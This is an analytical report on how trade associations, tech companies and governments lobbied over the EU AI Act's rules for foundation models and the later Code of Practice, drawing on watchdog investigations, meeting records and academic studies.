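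A company that answered yes would also not necessarily have had duties under the Council's text, because the system also had to be usable for high-risk purposes and the company could exclude those uses. In remarks that Allied for Startups left out, Klein himself called regulating GPAI "a reasonable idea" because most large models came from outside the EU, although he saw serious problems in the approach under discussion.

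### Deadlock in the trilogue

For the trilogue of 24 October 2023, the Spanish presidency proposed three tiers. All foundation models would meet transparency requirements, and "very capable" ones would also undergo outside testing. The third tier would cover general-purpose AI systems with very large numbers of users. Spain wanted to identify the very capable models by the amount of computation used to train them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs).

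Aleph Alpha, a German developer of language models, responded the same day in a joint statement, the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023). The signatories accepted tiers in principle but claimed that compute did not correlate with a model's capabilities. This was an overstatement, because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. Their other objection, that technical progress would keep forcing lawmakers to update the compute threshold, was sound.

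They proposed binding documentation and internal red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, for all foundation models. Developers of closed models would also need outside tests before release and independent audits afterwards. Aleph Alpha thus endorsed binding rules, although its founder, Jonas Andrulis, had told the German parliament that the costs of Article 28b were unforeseeable.

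Governments were already starting to oppose rules for foundation models. In an October paper, Bitkom welcomed an informal paper by France, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia and Ireland, and a statement by the German government, both of which aimed to remove foundation models from the Act. Table.Media reported that Parliament's negotiators walked out of a technical meeting on 10 November because the Spanish presidency lacked a clear mandate.

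The law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) describes a sudden U-turn by Germany, France and Italy under pressure from national AI companies, though Bitkom's account suggests that it was less sudden than it looked. France and Germany argued that the rules would harm domestic companies such as Mistral, a Paris start-up founded that spring, according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*. That argument does not show whether the governments had been persuaded by the companies, the trade associations or their own industrial policy.

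On 17 November Table.Media reported that the German and French industry federations BDI and MEDEF, both members of BusinessEurope, had written to the negotiators against a two-tier system. The next day the three governments circulated *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They wanted "mandatory self-regulation" for foundation models through codes of conduct. Developers would have to publish model cards, short documents describing a model's abilities, limits and test results. A governance body could check the cards, but the EU could introduce sanctions only later, if developers repeatedly broke the codes.

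The three countries had nearly half the EU's population and needed only one more government to block the law in the Council. Parliament therefore had to take their position seriously, regardless of the associations' lobbying.

On 23 November the Council's working party met to try to resolve the dispute. The same day, DigitalEurope and 32 national associations published the joint statement containing the €300,000 claim. They supported the "recent moves by Member States" to limit foundation model rules to transparency, and argued that nobody could measure whether a model was "high-impact". The statement cannot have prompted the governments' paper, which came out five days earlier. Individual members may have influenced their governments before then, as Bitkom had tried to do in October.

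Four days later CCIA, Developers Alliance, BSA, DOT Europe and two other associations issued a statement, which DOT Europe published. They objected to classifying models by criteria "not clearly linked to the level of risk" and opposed new copyright rules, but asked for a formal mechanism to make model providers share information with deployers. That day's technical negotiations also ended without progress, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

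German business did not fully support its government. In a statement of 30 November, the German AI Association (2023), which represents more than 400 AI firms, rejected tiers and compute thresholds but called for a defined list of minimum duties for model developers. It feared that without proper documentation, downstream firms would face liability risks they could not manage and might turn to the largest developers, which could afford to promise customers protection from legal claims. Many of the association's members built on other companies' models, which helps to explain why its position on this point was closer to that of the DIGITAL SME Alliance. The German chambers of commerce, DIHK, also wanted binding transparency requirements for foundation models.

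### The December deal

The final trilogue began on 6 December. Negotiators settled most of the rules on AI models during the first night, but disagreement over police use of AI prolonged the talks until late on 8 December.

The Act places duties on providers of all GPAI models and adds more for models with systemic risk, meaning those whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOPs. A common estimate for language models is:

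training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

The largest version of Llama 2 had 70 billion parameters (the values a model adjusts during training) and was trained on 2 trillion tokens (pieces of text). This implies about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOPs of training compute, a twelfth of the threshold. The models that Mistral and Aleph Alpha had released by then were also far below it. The threshold is less rigid than critics had feared, because a provider can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate models that used less compute or change the threshold.

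| Issue | What associations asked for | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for all models | CCIA Europe: rules for high-risk uses only, plus information for downstream firms. DigitalEurope, November 2023: transparency only | Technical documentation and information for downstream firms, whatever the use, plus the copyright duties below |
| Systemic-risk tier | DigitalEurope: no category of "high-impact" models. CCIA and Developers Alliance: no criteria without a clear link to risk | Extra duties to assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity; presumption above 10^25 FLOPs |
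| Copyright | No new rules | A policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs, and a public summary of training content |
| Open source | DigitalEurope: exemption for foundation models, including those under "similarly permissive" licences | Exemption from the documentation duties for free and open-source models without systemic risk; copyright duties still apply |
| Outside evaluation | CCIA Europe: no obligation to involve independent experts | Providers of systemic-risk models must test them but may do so internally; the Commission can order its own evaluation |

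The associations failed to keep rules for models out of the Act, and providers cannot avoid those rules by prohibiting high-risk uses. The three governments also failed to get self-regulation without initial sanctions, since the Commission can fine model providers. But most developers got much lighter duties than Article 28b would have imposed. They do not have to register their models or set up a quality management system, and only providers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce broad risks to society.

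The result on outside evaluation came close to what industry had wanted. Parliament had required independent experts and Spain had proposed vetted outside testers, while a *Joint letter from European industry players* (2023) called compulsory external testing regardless of risk "impractical and ineffective". The governments also preferred self-regulation, so we cannot tell from the wording alone whose objection influenced the result. Agence Europe's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* (2023) reports that Spain had proposed abolishing the open-source exemption. The exemption's survival was therefore a gain for DigitalEurope, though also for many researchers and small developers.

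DigitalEurope's director general, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, complained that the late rules on foundation models had overturned the risk-based approach, and CCIA Europe called the deal half-baked. Officials worked out the detailed wording over the following weeks. Member states' ambassadors approved the text unanimously on 2 February 2024, after France had dropped its reservations, and Parliament's committees and plenary followed in February and March. None of these votes changed the substance of the rules on foundation models.

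CCIA Europe had wanted a lasting exemption for existing models. The Act instead gave providers two more years to comply for models already on the market before 2 August 2025, when the general-purpose AI rules began to apply.

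## What the watchdogs documented, and what it shows about influence

Position papers and joint statements contain only what lobbyists were willing to publish. Most of the public evidence about their private contacts with lawmakers comes from Corporate Europe Observatory in Brussels and LobbyControl in Cologne, two groups that investigate corporate lobbying and campaign for stricter rules on it. The Observatory relies mainly on foundation grants, and LobbyControl on donations and supporting members. *Die Kampagne von Big Tech gegen den Datenschutz in Europa* (Duffy, 2026) presents their latest joint investigation, which concerns data protection.

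The groups take sides. Corporate Europe Observatory signed the 2023 statement against the high-risk filter, and its researcher Bram Vranken called for restrictions on Big Tech's access to the EU institutions in the group's *Big Tech’s last-minute blitz is further diluting the AI Act* (2023). But the groups publish many of the documents and data behind their claims, so others can check the claims.

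Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which run LobbyFacts, also add up the lobbying spending that the digital industry declares in the Transparency Register. *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) puts the total, which covers lobbying on all subjects, at €97 million in 2021, €113 million in 2023 and €151 million by early 2026. Thousands of people signed the two groups' petition to end the secrecy of trilogues. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, had already asked Parliament to consider publishing trilogue documents proactively.

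The Observatory's researchers used freedom-of-information requests, published meeting records and interviews to study lobbying on the AI Act. They requested documents from the Commission and the Swedish government, which had received companies' papers as a member of the Council. Individual MEPs are not subject to such requests, so papers that lobbyists sent only to them rarely become public. The researchers also interviewed about a dozen people close to the negotiations, some of them anonymously. The anonymous accounts help explain how the lobbying worked, but readers cannot check them.

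### Counting meetings

The meeting data came from Parltrack, which collects records from Parliament's website. For the first count, *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (Schyns, 2023) searched 35,287 recorded meetings for references to AI and sorted the lobbyists by type. Corporate Europe Observatory repeated this analysis in November 2023 for *Byte by byte* and added meetings with senior Commission officials.

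| Meetings on AI | Total | With companies and trade associations | With civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEPs, 2019 to mid-January 2023 | 1,012 | 565 (56%) | 130 (13%) |
| MEPs, January to mid-October 2023 | 277 | 185 (67%) | about 10% |
| Senior Commission officials, 2023 | 97 | 84 (87%) | 12 (12%) |

Only the first count separates companies (391 meetings) from trade associations (174). Google had the most meetings, with 28, less than 3% of the total. The consumer federation BEUC came second with 18, and two digital rights groups, EDRi and AlgorithmWatch, were also in the top ten. None of the five associations was in the top ten, so each had at most nine recorded meetings. DOT Europe, another association with Big Tech members, had nine.

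Whom MEPs met depended heavily on their party. Members of the conservative European People's Party and the liberal Renew group held 61% of the meetings with companies but only 23% of those with civil society. The Greens and the Left held nearly half of the civil society meetings. Campaigners told Schyns that Parliament was more receptive to them than the Council was.

Lobbying of MEPs peaked in March 2023, when Parliament's lead negotiators proposed treating systems that write complex texts without human oversight as high-risk. MEPs recorded 67 meetings on AI that month, including seven with the American Chamber of Commerce and four each with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. By June, Parliament had dropped the idea and adopted separate duties for foundation models. Corporate Europe Observatory considered this an apparent success for the lobbyists. The timing is consistent with that view, but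 conservative MEPs such as Axel Voss had also objected to the proposal, and companies then spent months fighting the new duties.

The records have large gaps. At the time, only rapporteurs and shadow rapporteurs, who negotiate a law for Parliament and its party groups, had to report their meetings. Some did so only after Schyns contacted them, and no member of the far-right Identity and Democracy group reported any meetings on AI. Neither Council diplomats nor MEPs' assistants had to report meetings, although one assistant told Schyns that lobbyists find it more productive to meet assistants, who do the drafting. The five associations may therefore have had many more contacts than were recorded.

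The figures are also an imprecise measure of lobbying on the AI Act. The first count began two years before the Commission proposed the Act and included meetings about a parliamentary committee on AI in general. A meeting labelled "digital policy" would not have counted, even if the AI Act took up most of it. The rise in the business share from 56% to 67% could partly reflect changes in which MEPs reported their meetings. Counting companies and associations together also hides disagreements among them. For example, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance is a trade association that wanted duties for model developers.

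Still, a count by journalists supports the general finding that large technology companies have unusual access. *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU* (Andersen, 2026) cites Financial Times figures showing that Google has had 302 meetings with EU decision-makers since the 2024 European election, Apple 257 and Amazon 239, more than any single European company. The count includes meetings on all subjects, and they took place after Parliament had approved the AI Act.

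A meeting record shows that a lobbyist had the chance to persuade an official, but not whether the official agreed or already held the same view. Schyns acknowledged that the Council's secrecy made it hard to tell how lobbying had worked there, but concluded that it "certainly appears to have had the desired effect". In the same report, Schyns predicted that strict obligations for general-purpose AI were "highly unlikely" to come out of the trilogues. Four months later Parliament voted for duties on every foundation model, and the final Act kept some duties for all general-purpose models.

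### What companies asked for in private

The documents are more informative than the meeting counts because they contain specific demands. In July 2022 Google told the Commission that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that several of the Act's requirements would be difficult or impossible for them to meet. Microsoft wrote to the Council's Czech presidency that the Act needed no section on such systems. BusinessEurope argued that regulating them broadly "defies the logic of the EU's risk-based approach". The companies and the association wanted much the same thing, but none of these documents shows that either directed the other.

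In 2023 Meta sent member states a 134-page table modelled on the four-column document that trilogue negotiators use. That document sets the Commission's, Parliament's and Council's versions side by side, with the draft agreement in the last column. Meta filled the last column with its own wording for dozens of articles and paragraphs, and gave reasons for the changes. An official who agreed with a suggestion could have pasted it into a draft. Corporate Europe Observatory noted that few civil society groups have the staff to produce such a document. The table shows how much work Meta put in, but not whether anyone used its suggestions, which would have to be traced through later drafts.

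Microsoft also wanted transparency rules for AI-generated content to cover only images, audio and video, and Google wanted them to cover only deep fakes. The final Act requires providers to mark generated text as well and to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. Both companies opposed having to disclose copyrighted training material, but the Act requires a public summary of training content. The Act came closer to Microsoft's position on the environment. Microsoft had asked for a focus on energy efficiency instead of environmental impact, and the Act requires model developers to document energy consumption but not wider environmental effects.

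Microsoft also asked member states to remove references to independent experts from the rules on foundation models. The final Act lets developers test their own models, but Microsoft was not the only one pushing for this. In August 2023 the US government suggested to European policymakers that such experts need only be "sufficiently" independent.

The Observatory also argued that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the trilogues. In a paper dated 13 October 2023, the company asked lawmakers to focus only on "the most capable category" of models, four days before the press reported that negotiators were considering a special tier for them. Someone may well have told Microsoft, but the idea was not new. Google had asked in early September for rules on only the most capable models, and only in high-risk uses. When the tier became a real prospect, Google asked negotiators to reject it.

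### Whom Allied for Startups speaks for

Allied for Startups signed BSA's September 2022 statement against rules for general-purpose AI. Sebastiano Toffaletti, secretary general of the DIGITAL SME Alliance, told Schyns that Big Tech companies had asked some small firms in its network to sign too. The Alliance advised them not to, because it saw no benefit for small firms.

Schyns was therefore surprised that a start-up network had signed, and pointed out that its sponsors included Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Allied for Startups replied that it forms all its positions in consultation with its member associations and that the proposed duties would also cover many European start-ups. It also says that sponsors have no voting rights.

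Three social democratic MEPs, Paul Tang, Christel Schaldemose and René Repasi, had already made a broader accusation. In 2022 they wrote to Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, about lobbying on the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. Techzine's *Big tech ‘shadow lobbying’ under fire in European Parliament* reports that they accused companies of using other groups to deceive policymakers. Techzine's *EU lawmakers accuse US big tech of shadow lobbying* reports that they then filed complaints with the EU's lobbying body against Google, Meta, Amazon and five lobby groups, including Allied for Startups and CCIA. The complaints did not concern the AI Act, and by February 2023 there had been no public follow-up.

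The charge has some force for general-purpose AI, since the network opposed duties that would have helped start-ups that rent models from other companies. However, start-ups that build their own models had good reason to oppose those duties too. Sponsorship does not show that a sponsor dictated the network's position, and no published document shows a company doing so on the AI Act. LobbyControl (2025) also shared a post accusing the network of under-reporting its lobbying budget for years. According to the post, the network had to act after the two watchdogs complained.

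### Academic studies

Political scientists disagree about how to measure lobbying success. One common method, preference attainment, compares what a group wanted with the first and final versions of a law:

success = distance from proposal to the group's position − distance from final law to that position

The result is positive if the law moved towards the group's position. On the high-risk filter, DigitalEurope and Microsoft would score above zero because the Commission's proposal had no filter and the final Act does. But any government that wanted a filter would also score above zero, as would any company that wanted one but never contacted a lawmaker. The method measures who got what they wanted, so researchers need other evidence, such as dated drafts or interviews with negotiators, to work out why the text changed.

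*AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023), the most systematic study of what organisations wanted from EU AI rules, analysed 505 submissions to Commission consultations in 2020, the year before the AI Act was proposed. It compared the views of companies and business associations with those of other organisations, such as NGOs, trade unions and research institutes, and used regressions to test whether the differences depended on the strength of a country's AI sector. It did not examine whether the submissions influenced the rules.

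Tallberg and colleagues found that all types of organisation expressed concerns about AI and supported some mandatory requirements. Business was less worried and favoured laxer rules, and the gap was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors. This fits the behaviour of the five associations, which accepted a law but tried to narrow it. But the researchers did not measure whether anyone's submission changed the Act, and they counted companies and business associations as one group.

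*Language at the Heart of Lobbying Dynamics* (Loehr, 2022), a master's thesis at Lund University, examined influence on the Act using computer-assisted text analysis instead of interviews with the lobbyists and politicians involved. It studied the public consultation, so it could not cover the trilogues, which began in 2023.

Researchers from four universities searched news coverage of major AI events for signs that companies were shaping regulation in their own interest, and identified 27 patterns of "corporate capture", according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. News coverage can help identify lobbying methods, but it cannot show how much those methods affected a particular article of the AI Act.

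### The Code of Practice

After the Act's adoption, lobbyists turned to the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which describes how model providers can comply with the Act. Companies that do not sign are still bound by the law but can show compliance in other ways (Chatham House, *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics*, 2025). Thirteen independent experts began drafting the Code in September 2024, with about 1,000 participants.

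The two watchdogs investigated the drafting together, and Corporate Europe Observatory published their findings in April 2025 as *Coded for Privileged Access*. They found that model providers had dedicated workshops with the experts leading the drafting. Fifteen US companies were invited, nearly half of the total. About 350 other organisations had to submit questions in advance through an online tool and could react to speakers only with emojis. Civil society got a workshop of its own only after the third draft, when organisers said only minor changes were still possible.

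Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that a Commission spokesperson denied any "structural favouring" and said everyone had the same opportunity to take part through the same channels. That is hard to reconcile with workshops open only to providers. However, the Act gives a legal basis for treating providers differently, because it lets the Commission's AI Office invite them to help draw up codes and gives other groups a supporting role. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, also accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access towards the end of the process.

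The treatment of discrimination is the clearest example of a change that followed a demand. The second draft included "large-scale, illegal discrimination" among the systemic risks that providers had to assess. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for assessment of this risk to be optional, and the third draft made that change. The watchdogs inferred that the two companies had coordinated, though both could have copied the wording from a third party, such as a trade association.

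The drafters made a specific change soon after a specific request, which is stronger evidence of influence than a resemblance between a position paper and a law. They could also have had a legal reason, since the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the most capable models, and less capable models can discriminate too. The final Code of July 2025 did not restore discrimination to the list of risks that every signatory to its safety chapter must assess.

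The third draft also softened the copyright rules. It replaced a duty to check other parties' datasets for copyright problems with a duty to make "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about them. BusinessEurope had told the Swedish government that copyright was the "make or break" chapter of the Code. Google and Microsoft had objected to the earlier wording, and Meta's chief lobbyist had said the company would not sign without significant changes. The threat gave providers leverage that lobbyists did not have over the AI Act, since a voluntary code achieves little if the main companies refuse to sign. Despite the changes, Meta refused to sign the final version.

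The watchdogs also complained to the Ombudsman about the consultants who supported the drafting, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. They objected to Wavestone and Intellera because of their business ties to model providers, and to the think tank CEPS because its corporate members included Google, Meta and Microsoft. Such ties are a reason for disclosure, but they do not determine what an organisation says. In 2021, for example, CEPS publicly corrected an inflated estimate of the AI Act's costs, although a higher figure would have suited those members.

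### The associations' replies

In January 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared lobbying papers with the Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package that combined the AI omnibus with proposals to loosen data protection law. They found close matches. For example, DigitalEurope had asked for registration to be abolished, and the Commission proposed abolishing it for systems exempted through the filter. The comparison covered only the proposal, and lawmakers later kept the registration requirement for those systems. The groups did not attribute every change to Big Tech. They thought insurers' lobbying had been decisive in weakening the data protection rules on automated decisions.

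Corporate Europe Observatory published a second report alone in February. It covered lobbying against the planned Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law. Business and Human Rights Centre's *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU* lists the organisations the centre invited to respond to each report. Developers Alliance was not among them. BusinessEurope did not respond to the February report, and CCIA declined to comment.

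DIGITALEUROPE answered both reports in one statement on 23 February. It accused the Observatory of selectively attributing positions to it based on a few large members, and said its AI proposals mainly addressed compliance problems in industries such as machinery and health technology. That is a fair objection to treating the association as a front for Big Tech, but DIGITALEUROPE did not dispute making the requests the watchdogs quoted, including the one to abolish registration.

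Allied for Startups (2026) replied on the same day, but only to the report on the Digital Fairness Act, and did not mention its sponsors. It denied trying to block digital rights protections and said it wanted to avoid duplicate rules and protect start-ups that depend on targeted advertising.
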